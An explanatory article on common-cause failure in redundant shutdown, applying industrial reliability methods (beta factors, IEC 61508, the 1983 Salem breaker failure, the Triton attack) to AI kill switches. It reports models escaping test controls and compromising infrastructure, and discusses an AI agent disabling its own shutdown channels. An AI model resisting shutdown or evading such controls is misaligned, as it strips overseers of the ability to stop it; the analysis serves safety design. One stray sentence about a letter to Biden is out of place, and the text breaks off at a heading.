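# Common-cause failure and the independence assumption in redundant AI shutdown

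## How redundant shutdown is supposed to work

Redundant shutdown means giving a machine's operators several ways to stop it, so that if one fails, another can still work. Chemical plants, oil wells and railways have long relied on it. In 2026, companies and lawmakers began to propose it for AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks on computers, such as running code, sending messages and making payments. One reason was an incident that July. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, research models at OpenAI got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of the infrastructure of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

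The argument for having several ways to shut down an AI is that if each one rarely fails, they should almost never all fail at once. This holds only if the failures are independent. For about fifty years, reliability engineers have studied what happens when they are not.

### The parts of a shutdown channel

A shutdown channel is one complete way of stopping an AI system. It has five stages: detecting the need to stop, deciding to stop, sending the command, acting on it, and confirming that the system has stopped. These stages extend a scheme used in industry. Lundteigen and Rausand (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a lecture series at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, split a safety function into a sensor that monitors the process, a logic solver that decides whether to act, and a final element, such as a valve or a circuit breaker, that carries out the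 physical action.

A shutdown valve on a gas pipeline shows why the chain needs a last stage. *Failures and failure analysis*, a summary of a chapter from Rausand's textbook, describes an example in which a detector registers an emergency, an electric signal goes to the valve's control system, hydraulic pressure drains from the valve's actuator, and the valve closes. Sand or a broken spring may keep the valve open, or it may close too slowly. It may also close but leak, so that gas still flows even though every earlier stage has worked. An operator who checks only the command, or even the valve's position, will think the danger is over.

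An action that an AI agent has started can continue after the agent is stopped, much as a closed valve can still leak. Gulf News describes a hypothetical agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system when its operator stops it. The agent is idle and the dashboard shows no activity, but the payment still goes through. A stop can also fail by being too slow. In industry, a shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds but takes 20 has failed. The operators of an AI system likewise have to decide how fast a stop must be before anyone can count failures.

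Proposals for AI shutdown mostly involve four kinds of channel. The most direct is to stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room does this. The software that runs the model must get permission from a central service before each request, and a stopped job gets none, although the job's own code keeps running. That code can matter because, as University of Florida law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in the news article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, an agent consists of a model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that supplies its memory, and a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's.

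Operators can also revoke credentials, the keys and passwords that let an agent use other services. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that firms give each agent workload its own identity, so that they can withdraw its access without affecting anything else. The model may keep running, but the services behind those credentials should reject its requests. Operators can also cut network connections, a blunter measure with wider effects. According to Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that an emergency control may have to break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. The last option, cutting the power, does not stop copies running in other buildings, but within one building or data centre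 it "could be trivially easy", according to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

Each of these four names describes only the act of stopping. A person or system must still detect the need to stop and give the order, and a monitor that serves all four channels is part of each one. Lundteigen and Rausand note the same feature in industrial plants, where one logic solver may serve several safety functions.

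### Multiplying the failures

A demand is an occasion that calls for shutdown, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that a channel does not work when a demand comes. For equipment that is usually idle, this probability depends heavily on testing, because a broken channel can go unnoticed until someone tests or needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, therefore define it as an average over the interval between tests. Suppose a channel breaks at random about once in 50 years, and staff test it once a year and repair it if necessary. The chance that it is broken rises from close to zero just after a test to about 1 in 50 just before the next. The average over the year is about 1 in 100, or λτ/2, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests.

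One failure in 100 demands is an ordinary figure. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels. A channel with this record sits on the border between the lowest two grades, according to the standard's table as reproduced in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*.

Redundancy promises much more. A one-out-of-n arrangement has n channels, and any single working channel is enough to stop the system. Lundteigen and Rausand illustrate it with three shutdown valves in a row on one pipeline: any valve that closes stops the flow, so the arrangement survives the loss of two. It has a price, since any of the three can also close by mistake, and an unwanted stop interrupts production and may create hazards of its own during the restart. But for the arrangement to miss a genuine demand, all three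 valves must fail on that same demand, an event known as joint failure. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The strictest grade in IEC 61508 covers failure probabilities from one in 10,000 down to one in 100,000. Three ordinary channels thus appear to have a combined failure probability ten times lower than the bottom of that range, and a fourth would divide that probability by another hundred.

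News reports on AI shutdown tend to describe the channels as layers. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, for instance, lists blocking users, revoking network privileges, stopping communication between servers and freezing computing resources. Engineers in the process industry also draw a plant's protections as layers, like those of an onion, and Lundteigen and Rausand call the independence of each layer from the others an important premise of that model. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities assumes the same independence.

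### What the product rule leaves out

The rule that always holds is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where A is the failure of one channel, B the failure of another, and "P(B given A)" the chance that the second fails on a demand on which the first has failed. With a third channel, C, the product gains a further factor, P(C given A and B). Only if the failure of A has no bearing on B may one write P(B) in place of P(B given A), and so get back to the simple product. Engineers speak of positive dependence when one failure makes the other more likely. Negative dependence exists too. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives the case of two machines that heat or shake each other, so that the breakdown of one improves conditions for its neighbour. He adds that positive dependence is usually the kind that matters.

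How far the two calculations can diverge is easy to see in an invented example. Let three channels each fail once in 100 demands, and let all three wait for a decision from the same engineer on call, who misses one alarm in 200. Half of each channel's failures then come from the missed alarms, and on a missed alarm the other two channels fail as well. P(B given A) is slightly more than one half, where the simple product assumes 1/100. Joint failure occurs on about one demand in 200, which is 5,000 times as often as one in a million. Seven more channels behind the same engineer would leave the figure almost where it was. (Engineers call the fraction of a channel's failures that strikes all the channels at once the beta factor; here it is one half.)

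If staff test all three channels on the same day, joint failure is more likely than the product of the channels' average failure probabilities. Each channel's chance of being broken rises through the year, so all three are least reliable at the same time. Multiplying the probabilities is correct for any single day, but the average of those daily products is larger than the product of the averages. For two such channels, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* gives the independent part of the joint failure probability as (λτ)²/3, whereas squaring the average would give (λτ)²/4. For three channels, the same calculation doubles the result, from one in a million to two in a million. This correction is small, and staggering the test dates would reduce it.

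Often nobody knows how strongly the failures depend on each other. Probability theory still sets limits, which mathematicians call the Fréchet inequalities. For two channels they are

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit follows from the general rule because P(B given A) cannot exceed one. Joint failure includes the failure of the best channel, so it cannot happen more often than that channel fails, however many channels there are. If a power cut-off fails once in 1,000 demands and two other channels each fail once in 50, joint failure can be as frequent as once in 1,000 demands, and it will be if the other two always fail when the cut-off does. For three channels that each fail once in 100 demands, the joint failure rate can be anywhere from zero to one in 100. At one demand a year, the operators might expect a failed shutdown once in a million years if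 they multiply the three rates, and once in a century at the upper limit. The test records for each separate channel would be identical in both cases.

Those records cannot show whether the channels are independent, because testing one channel at a time measures P(A) and P(B) but not P(B given A). Testing all the channels together would measure it, but slowly. Operators would need about three million realistic demands without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident, from testing alone, that joint failure is rarer than one in a million. In practice, a claim of independence has to rest on knowledge of how the channels work. Industrial rules for protection layers therefore place the burden of proof on the designers. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that it has no potential for a common-cause failure with any other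 layer they claim.

Many AI safety researchers favour defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safety techniques at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven such techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, to find out how much their weaknesses overlap. It notes that if every technique failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection.

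### Shared causes

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more channels fail as a direct result of one shared cause. Definitions vary in detail, and none has been generally accepted in almost five decades of study, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. They divide the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a channel failed, and a coupling factor, a property that explains why more than one failed by exposing several channels to the same cause.

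If two pressure sensors read a vessel through the same tap and solids plug it, both sensors miss a rise in pressure. The plugging is the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Even with separate taps, a technician could calibrate both sensors wrongly, and the coupling factor would then be the shared staff and procedures. Rausand advises looking for every kind of similarity, including the same design, hardware, software, installers, maintenance crew, instructions, surroundings or location. In AI shutdown, the service that stops inference and the service that revokes credentials might both rely on one security certificate. If it expired because nobody renewed it, both services could fail. The missed renewal would be the root cause and the shared certificate would be the coupling factor.

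The failures can happen at different times. Rausand notes that humidity in a room full of gas detectors may ruin them one by one, with long gaps between failures. If nobody tests the detectors during that time, none of them will work when there is a gas leak.

Some shared causes do no harm because the design makes them trigger an unwanted stop. Lundteigen and Rausand call a device "de-energize-to-trip" if it acts when it loses power, like a valve that closes when its supply fails. A blackout then shuts the plant down, when it might otherwise have disabled the shutdown system. OpenAI says it built Control Room on a similar principle, so that model output stops if Control Room goes down. The principle suits systems that are always safe to halt, unlike an aircraft engine in flight.

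Several channels can also fail together in a cascade, where one failure causes the next. Rausand describes a first item that fails and shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail in turn. Suppose that the service for stopping inference crashes, and that operators and automatic monitors then send so many requests to the credential service that it crashes too. The expired certificate, by contrast, would have made both services fail even if they had no connection. Spare capacity or a barrier between the two services would prevent the cascade but not the failures caused by the certificate.

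### Copies, variety and distance

Whether an extra channel helps depends largely on the type of fault. Random hardware failures come from physical wear and occur at unpredictable times, so two relays of the same make will rarely burn out in the same hour. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, manufacture, installation or procedure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the examples of a valve installed backwards, a gas detector with its protective cover left on after commissioning, and software errors. Such a fault can stay hidden for years, but it causes a failure every time the triggering condition occurs, and repairs usually don't remove it unless the design or procedure also changes.

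Copying a channel also copies its systematic faults. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude that a replicated systematic failure becomes a common-cause failure as soon as similar conditions trigger it. This matters for AI shutdown because stopping inference, revoking credentials and blocking network traffic depend largely on software. Running the same stop program on a hundred servers gives good protection against a burnt-out disk, but no more protection against a mistake in the program than running it on one server.

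Redundancy means only that more than one element performs the same function. Diversity means that the channels use different designs or principles, such as a software command and a mechanical breaker. Separation means that they share no parts, credentials, people or information. A system can have either diversity or separation without the other. Three stop programs written by different teams but run on a single server are diverse, but would all fail if the server failed. Three identical relays in different buildings are separate, but may have the same manufacturing defect. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend both measures to reduce coupling factors. They also recommend simple designs, because complexity can hide unintended couplings.

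### Accident and deliberate defeat

The causes described so far are all accidental. Solids in a tap have no connection with when a plant needs to shut down, and analysts assume this in their models. Lundteigen and Rausand note that analysts often treat demands as a Poisson process, with demands arriving at random, at a steady average rate, regardless of the state of the channels.

A burglar does not fit that model. He cuts the telephone line, disables the siren and only then opens the safe, so the demand comes because the protections are already down. They fail together because one person planned it, even though they may share no component, software or maintenance crew. Records of past breakdowns are little help in estimating his chances, since he can look for a rare condition, such as a detector left in bypass mode, that an accident would coincide with only once in many years.

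In a chemical plant, people may sabotage the shutdown system, but the boiler it shuts down cannot. An AI agent may be able to sabotage its own shutdown. IT Brew asks why agents that can escape their bounds to complete a task could not also turn off a kill switch. An agent would not have to be conscious or fear its end to do this. It cannot complete a task once operators have stopped it, so a wide enough search for ways to complete the task may turn up ways to prevent the stop. A resisting system is an AI system whose search for ways to reach its goal includes ways to avoid a shutdown.

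For a resisting system, P(B given A) is the probability that it can keep its credentials after getting around the stop on inference. If the same skills and access work against both channels, this probability may be close to one, and the system the operators want to stop would itself be the shared cause of both failures. The probability may be far lower if defeating the second channel requires something the system lacks, such as physical access to a breaker in a locked room. It can't be estimated by simply multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities or from a history of accidental faults.

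## The engineering view: dependence can be estimated and reduced

Engineers in functional safety, the field that covers industrial emergency shutdown, fire detection and similar systems, usually assume that some dependence between redundant channels always remains. Two valves on the same oil platform, for example, are exposed to the same weather, and the same technicians usually service both. Designers can find many of these shared causes, remove some and protect the channels against others. They can then estimate the remaining dependence and include it in the probability of joint failure.

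On this view, the one-in-a-million figure for three ordinary channels is an arithmetic mistake and does not count against redundancy. If the operators of an AI system allowed for shared causes of failure, they would get a worse figure, though it might still be good enough. They would also learn whether to spend money on another channel or on better separation between the channels they have.

Analysts begin with the shared causes they can name, such as a power failure, a calibration error or a shared piece of equipment. In what Rausand calls explicit modelling, each cause gets its own entry and probability in the reliability model. The engineer on call who misses one alarm in 200 would be such an entry. Some shared causes are hard to spot. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes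 a plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines, though the fault had seemed to be in the valves themselves. Ideally, an analyst would model that unit as a separate component.

Other shared causes are too numerous or obscure to list, so analysts account for them with a single number. The most common choice is the beta factor, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces it to the nuclear industry in 1974 and counts 20 distinct beta-factor models in the literature since.

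### Splitting the failure rate

Let λ be the rate at which one channel breaks down in a way that would prevent a stop and that nobody notices until the next test. The beta-factor model splits this rate into two parts:

λ = βλ + (1 − β)λ

The first part covers failures from shared causes, which in this model always affect every channel at once, and the second covers failures that affect only one channel. Rausand points out that β is also a conditional probability. If a test reveals a broken channel, β is the probability that a shared cause broke it and all the others.

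Suppose two channels form a one-out-of-two arrangement, and staff test both every τ hours. The shared causes act like a single channel with the failure rate βλ, so they contribute βλτ/2 to the average probability of joint failure. The channels can also fail separately within the same interval. At time t after a test, each has failed on its own with a probability of about (1 − β)λt. Squaring this and averaging it over the interval gives ((1 − β)λτ)²/3. The total is

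P(joint failure) ≈ βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

IEC 61508 has a longer formula for the same arrangement, with terms for repair time and for failures that automatic self-tests catch. If those terms are negligible, it reduces to the expression above. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a tutorial from the 61508 Association, a cross-industry group, includes the longer formula.

With n channels, the second term becomes ((1 − β)λτ)ⁿ/(n + 1), which shrinks quickly as n grows. The first term, βλτ/2, does not depend on n, so in this model adding channels cannot bring the probability of joint failure below that value.

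### Two channels, then three

A channel that fails twice per million hours, or about once in 57 years, and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) will fail on about 0.0088 of demands, or one in 114. The table shows how the probability that every channel fails changes as designers add channels, for three values of β.

| Channels | β = 0 (independent) | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
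| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00019 | 0.00096 |
| 3 | 0.0000013 | 0.000089 | 0.00088 |

If the channels were independent, the second one would make a failed shutdown about 86 times rarer. With β at 10 percent, it makes a failed shutdown only nine times rarer, and shared causes account for 91 percent of the remaining joint failures. A third channel then lowers the probability of joint failure from 0.00096 to 0.00088, which hardly justifies adding it. Keeping two channels and cutting β to 1 percent lowers the probability to 0.00019. A third channel would then be easier to justify, because it would more than halve the remaining probability.

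More detailed calculations follow the same pattern. The 61508 Association calculates the failure probability of a system that guards against excess pressure with three pressure transmitters, a logic solver and two valves. With yearly tests and a β of 10 percent for the transmitters and valves, the system fails on about one demand in 777. The two valves contribute about four-fifths of that probability, and roughly nine-tenths of their contribution comes from shared-cause failures.

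Like beta, the share of faults that yearly tests detect is uncertain. In the same example, the result worsens to one failure in 295 demands when the analyst accounts for the faults these tests miss. Opening and closing a valve, for instance, will show whether it sticks but not whether it leaks.

Rausand criticises the model because it keeps the total failure rate λ fixed, so lowering β raises the rate of independent failures, (1 − β)λ. In reality, a cover that keeps sea spray off two detectors prevents some failures altogether rather than making them independent. The C-factor model, a variant, avoids this problem by defining the rate of shared failures as a fraction of the independent rate, so the total falls when designers remove a shared cause. The difference is slight when β is small.

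### Scoring a design

Designers can lower β by reducing either the root causes or the coupling factors. Hauge and colleagues give examples of both from the oil industry. Sand filters prevent erosion and training prevents calibration errors, which are both root causes. Moving two pressure transmitters to different sections of pipe does not remove a root cause, but makes it less likely to affect both transmitters. Often designers can only reduce the coupling factors, because they cannot change root causes such as the weather or the acidity of the oil.

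Diversity is one way to weaken the coupling, but Hauge and colleagues warn that it can lead to new errors, because the more types of device a plant has, the less familiar its technicians will be with each. They consider diversity valuable for measuring liquid levels, where a single measuring principle may fail as the density of the liquid changes. They expect less benefit from it for valves and pressure transmitters.

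A designer then has to turn all these measures into a value for β, usually before the plant exists and without any records of failures. Annex D of Part 6 of IEC 61508 provides a checklist for the purpose. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, it has 37 questions in eight groups:

- physical separation of the channels
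- diversity and redundancy
- complexity and maturity of the design
- analysis of past failures and feedback into the design
- procedures and human interaction
- competence, training and safety culture
- control of the environment, such as temperature and access
- environmental testing

The questions are fairly concrete. They include whether the channels' signal cables run separately at all positions, whether different people maintain each channel at different times, whether the channels' designers worked without communicating with each other, and whether locked cabinets or similar measures limit access to the equipment.

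Each "yes" adds a set number of points. The designer totals them and reads β from a table, which gives 0.5 to 5 percent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and final elements such as valves. The best-defended pair of valves gets a β one-tenth that of the worst-defended pair. In the example above, the probability of joint failure on demand would be 0.00019 with the lower β and 0.00096 with the higher.

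The designer also works out a second β for failures that automatic self-tests detect. A shared cause may break one channel some time before the other, and a self-test that finds the first failure gives staff a chance to act before the second. The rate of common-cause failure is then the rate of undetected failures times their β, plus the rate of detected failures times theirs.

Many of the questions would apply to AI shutdown with little change. Operators could ask whether the same team wrote the services for stopping inference and revoking credentials, or whether the two services exchange any information beyond what testing requires. The answers would reveal weaknesses but would not yield a trustworthy β, because the points and the table reflect expert judgement about industrial hardware.

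Even for that hardware, Hauge and colleagues find the scoring insensitive, because a designer usually has to improve the answers to several questions before β moves to the next value. Better separation alone may not change β at all. Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the standard gives no basis for the points, so nobody can know how much an added question about a new technology should count.

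Their own proposal adds 33 questions, many of them on human factors and programmable controllers, and caps β at 10 percent if the organisation's safety culture is strong, 20 percent if it is moderate and 30 percent if it is poor. These changes make the method easier to extend, but the caps come from judgement and experience too, so the new method has no firmer basis in data than the old one.

How a scoring scheme combines its scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes an older scheme in which an assessor scores each of 19 defences from zero (excellent) to one (useless) and multiplies the scores together. If 18 defences are almost useless, at 0.99 each, and the last is good, at 0.1, the product is a respectable 8.3 percent. Under a scheme that adds up penalties, the same design would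 get close to the worst possible rating.

### Values from operating experience

SINTEF used the more direct method of counting failures. Hauge and colleagues met with the people who ran the equipment at six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, covering three to four years at each facility. They looked for hidden failures that would have prevented a device from working on demand, and checked which ones shared a cause with others found at about the same time. The table compares their suggested β values with those in a widely used Norwegian handbook from 2013.

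| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Number in common-cause events | Suggested β | Handbook β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

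Every suggested value is at least about twice the handbook's and above 10 percent, the most that the IEC checklist can give for such equipment. Before these values were suggested, the industry had relied mainly on expert judgement and figures from nuclear power. For the pair of channels in the worked example, raising β from 5 to 12 percent would raise the probability of joint failure from 0.00053 to 0.0011, which would drop the pair from the second-strictest grade in IEC 61508 to the third.

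The exact percentages are much less certain than their direction, as the records for level transmitters show. Of 54 hidden failures, 41 occurred singly and 13 occurred in three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 percent. A second method, which treats every common-cause event as if it had affected only two devices, gives 13 percent. A third, which assumes that the transmitters belong to groups of nine, gives 18 percent. Without the single event that affected nine transmitters, the first method would give 9 percent.

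The raw counts may also be too high, because Hauge and colleagues counted failures with the same cause even if the devices were in different parts of a plant and did not back each other up. They allowed for this to some extent: the value they suggest for shutdown valves is half the raw share of 24 percent (68 of 279 failures). The facilities also differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain kinds of equipment.

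Govardhan Rao, by contrast, argues that the IEC checklist's estimates are often too pessimistic and lead railway companies to add unnecessary and costly safety features. The two findings concern different industries, so they could both be right, but the SINTEF study shows that a designer cannot assume the checklist errs on the safe side.

Govardhan Rao also finds, from historical safety data, that common-cause failures on railways came mainly from how people operated the equipment, while the checklist concentrates on design. A β estimated at the design stage can therefore become outdated as staff, procedures and settings change. Hauge and colleagues recommend regular reviews of failures during operation, partly for this reason.

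### When a shared cause strikes only some channels

The level transmitters also show a weakness in the beta-factor model. In a group of nine, the model allows for one failure or nine, but never two. This hardly matters for a pair of channels, but for three or more, the model can overestimate the chance that all of them fail, and it misses events that disable only some of them.

The multiple-Greek-letter model handles this with further conditional probabilities. In this model, β is the probability that a failed channel shares its failure with at least one other, and γ is the probability that a third channel has then failed as well. Larger groups need δ and further letters. If β is 10 percent and γ is one half in the worked example, the probability that all three channels fail is about 0.00045, half of what the simpler model gives. A third channel therefore reduces the risk of total failure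 more than the table above suggests, provided that some shared causes do leave it working.

Analysts who use the alpha-factor model count events instead of failed devices. The alpha factors are the fractions of events that affect one device, two devices and so on. If the level transmitters do belong to groups of nine, 41 of the 44 events affected one device, two affected two devices each and one affected all nine, so the alpha factors are about 93, 5 and 2 percent. The model's advantage is that analysts can read these fractions directly from maintenance records.

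The multiple-beta model, which SINTEF uses, keeps a single β for any two channels and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the number of channels in the group and how many must work. IEC 61508 has similar multipliers. When two of three sensors must work, the multiplier is 1.5, because the failure of any of the three possible pairs disables the group. In the 61508 Association's example, this correction changes the result from one failure in 777 demands to one in 717.

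These models describe partial failures better, but they need more data, and data on common-cause failures are already scarce. An analyst who has seen three shared events can roughly estimate β, but would have almost no data to support each figure when estimating β, γ and δ separately.

### Channels of unlike design

Most of these models also assume that every channel fails at the same rate and that any two are as likely to fail together as any other two. These assumptions are reasonable for three identical valves but fit AI shutdown poorly, because one channel may be software and another a circuit breaker.

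Shorthill and colleagues use a modified beta-factor model, which Kančev and Čepin proposed in 2012, for channels that share some coupling factors but not others. The analyst sorts the channels into groups, one for each coupling factor, and gives each group its own β. A channel may belong to several groups, and its total β is the sum of those groups' β values.

Suppose that the services for stopping inference and revoking credentials run on the same server, and that one team maintains both services and the network cut-off. An analyst might assign a β of 5 percent to the team and 10 percent to the server. For each of the two services, 15 percent of failures would then be shared with another channel, but only 5 percent would disable all three. The analyst can use this calculation to decide which connection to remove first for the greatest benefit. Its main restriction is that all the channels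 must still have the same overall failure probability.

Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, goes further and gives each channel its own probability of failing when a shared event, such as a power surge, occurs. One of his examples combines a mechanical switch at 4 percent, a digital transmitter at 8 percent and an analogue sensor at 5 percent. The chance that one surge disables all three is

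0.04 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.00016

or one in 6,250. In Nero's case studies, which concern systems that fail when a certain number of their channels do, this method lowers the estimated effect of shared events by 4 to 28 percent compared with using the same value for every channel.

However, Nero's multiplication assumes that once a surge has happened, the channels fail independently of one another. But surges vary in strength, and one strong enough to destroy the transmitter is more likely than an average surge to destroy the sensor too. The method thus reintroduces, for failures after a surge, the independence assumption that the beta factor was meant to replace.

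It also changes the meaning of β. Nero defines β as the chance that a shared event disables one channel, but he proposes to take its value partly from the IEC checklist, which engineers designed for the standard meaning. Used this way, the method could make a system look much safer than it is.

### Why regulators limit the claim

A designer can calculate almost any reliability by assuming a small enough β. If two shutdown systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and β is 1 percent, they would fail together about once in a million demands. No operator could check this figure by testing, and a single overlooked cause that disabled both systems once in 50,000 demands would make the real rate of joint failure about 20 times higher.

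Some regulators therefore limit the reliability that designers may claim for a redundant system, even when their calculations support a higher figure. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), that adding redundancy does not raise the reliability claim indefinitely, because the lines of defence may share an origin or a weakness. ONR expects designers to apply and justify an "appropriate common cause cut-off".

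A cut-off is a lower limit on the probability of joint failure that designers can claim. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the designers of the two systems above could claim no better than that, even though their model gives one in a million. The difference allows for shared causes that nobody has thought of. The strictest grade in IEC 61508 also stops at one in 100,000.

ONR also does not accept several copies of the same equipment as sufficient proof of redundancy. In its guide, for example, it advises combining different types of pressure-relief valves. For civil reactors, the 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* calls for at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems, each able to complete the shutdown by itself. This requirement would protect against a fault like the one at the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, where two breakers of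 the same design both failed to open.

### Scarce data and faults without a rate

Engineers who use these methods acknowledge that they have little data. Hauge and colleagues describe the available figures for the oil industry as very limited, and the maintenance records behind their study often left out the cause of a failure. Staff tended to replace a broken detector with another of the same type without asking why it had broken, or to free a stuck valve with lubricant and put it back into service. If nobody looks for the root cause, a common-cause failure may be mistaken for several independent failures.

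The study covers sensors, valves and dampers, but not the logic units that decide whether to act, because the facilities did not label logic units separately and recorded too few failures in them. This gap matters for AI shutdown because an AI shutdown channel consists largely of such logic.

Software raises a deeper problem because its faults are systematic. How often a program fails depends on how often the triggering conditions arise, which may change from week to week. The record of past failures also loses its value once someone corrects the program. Many engineers conclude that the failure rate from systematic faults can't be usefully estimated.

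IEC 61508 largely reflects this position. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010), describes Annex D of Part 6 as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures. For software, the standard relies on development and testing methods that become more demanding with each grade, and does not require a failure probability. The draft third edition of Part 6, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors but still limits Annex D to hardware.

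Shorthill and colleagues think nuclear plants need an estimate of common-cause software failure because digital controls are replacing analogue ones. They adapt an older scoring method so that β can range from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, and give the most weight to software diversity and human interaction. The upper limit is so high because redundant controllers may run the same program on the same inputs.

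The model's β of 99.9 percent is consistent with the qualitative argument against copying a program. The intermediate values are harder to defend because the weights come from expert judgement, which the authors used because the data to check them do not exist. The scores can help a designer decide which of two designs is more exposed to shared mistakes, but they are weak evidence that β is 20 percent in one and 40 percent in the other.

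### Causes that do not adapt

The common-cause failures in SINTEF's records come from things like sand, cold, corrosion, poor materials and faulty maintenance. These causes don't adapt to the plant's design, so designers who move one of two detectors out of the sea spray can expect fewer joint failures. A value of β estimated from past failures can therefore help predict joint failures at the next plant, as long as similar causes occur there about as often and the channels are about as exposed to them.

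Someone who wants the shutdown to fail does respond to the design. ONR notes that nuclear engineers took defence in depth from the military, where the barriers were meant to stop an attack. But the methods for estimating β cover accidents, and IEC 61508 leaves deliberate interference mostly to other standards. In the draft third edition of Part 1, IEC explains that the series requires designers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards and risks, but sets no further requirements for dealing with it. A β of 5 or 10 percent therefore does not describe an attack like Triton, in which intruders planted malware in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in 2017.

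The same would be true if an AI system resisted shutdown and was itself the common cause. Its operators might separate two channels and correctly lower their estimate of β for fires, expired certificates and maintenance errors, but they still would not know whether the system could defeat both channels.

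## Two failures of redundant shutdown systems in industry

The breakers at Salem and the safety controllers in the Triton attack were designed to shut a plant down when something went wrong. Engineers had duplicated the critical parts in both systems, but in each a single cause affected all the copies: poor maintenance at Salem and a group of intruders in the Triton attack.

### Two breakers and one neglected part

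Salem Unit 1, in New Jersey, is a pressurised water reactor designed by Westinghouse. Electric power holds its control rods above the core. Cutting the power makes the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction, which engineers call a trip or scram. In 1983 the power passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would trip the reactor (a one-out-of-two arrangement).

Just after midnight on 25 February, the water in one of the plant's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, fell too low. The protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983) reported that operators shut down the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later and that no harm was done.

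Each breaker had an undervoltage device, a coil that holds a latch in place while current flows through it. The automatic signal cuts the current, and the latch should then move and open the breaker. Friction had jammed the latch in both breakers. Salem's staff had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983. After a breaker of the same type malfunctioned at another plant, Westinghouse issued a bulletin in 1974 recommending regular lubrication, but Salem's owner said it did not know of the bulletin. The Westinghouse representative who supervised the January maintenance did not know of it either. According to NRC staff, the work orders classed that maintenance as unrelated to safety, so nobody reviewed its quality.

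The breakers therefore shared a design, a maintenance crew, years of neglect and the same missing instructions. The design also left little room for neglect. The undervoltage device delivered only slightly more force than it needed to open the breaker, according to NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983). At that meeting, in May, an NRC task force presented its findings on what Salem meant for other plants, which it published as NUREG-1000. The manufacturers had considered the breakers reliable because industry used them widely, but most of that use was with a different tripping device.

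There had been earlier warnings about this type of breaker. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes reports of pairs in which one breaker had failed. One report came from Salem's second reactor, where dirt and corrosion jammed a breaker on 6 January 1983. The other breaker opened and tripped the reactor, so the redundancy worked. Staff then serviced all the breakers on Unit 1, and every one passed its test, but the unit's two trip breakers failed together the next month.

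Before Salem, NRC staff estimated that a Westinghouse reactor would fail to trip on about 3 in 100,000 demands. At ten demands a year, that is one failure in roughly 3,300 years of operation. After Salem, they raised the estimate to about 2 in 10,000, according to NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003). The letter to Biden mentions only a doubling. The task force estimated that trip breakers at US plants, excluding Salem, failed about once in 1,000 demands. If that figure describes a single breaker, two independent breakers would both fail about once in a million demands. The revised estimate of 2 in 10,000 is 200 times higher, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 20 percent if breaker failures account for all of the estimate.

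### Why nobody noticed the first failure

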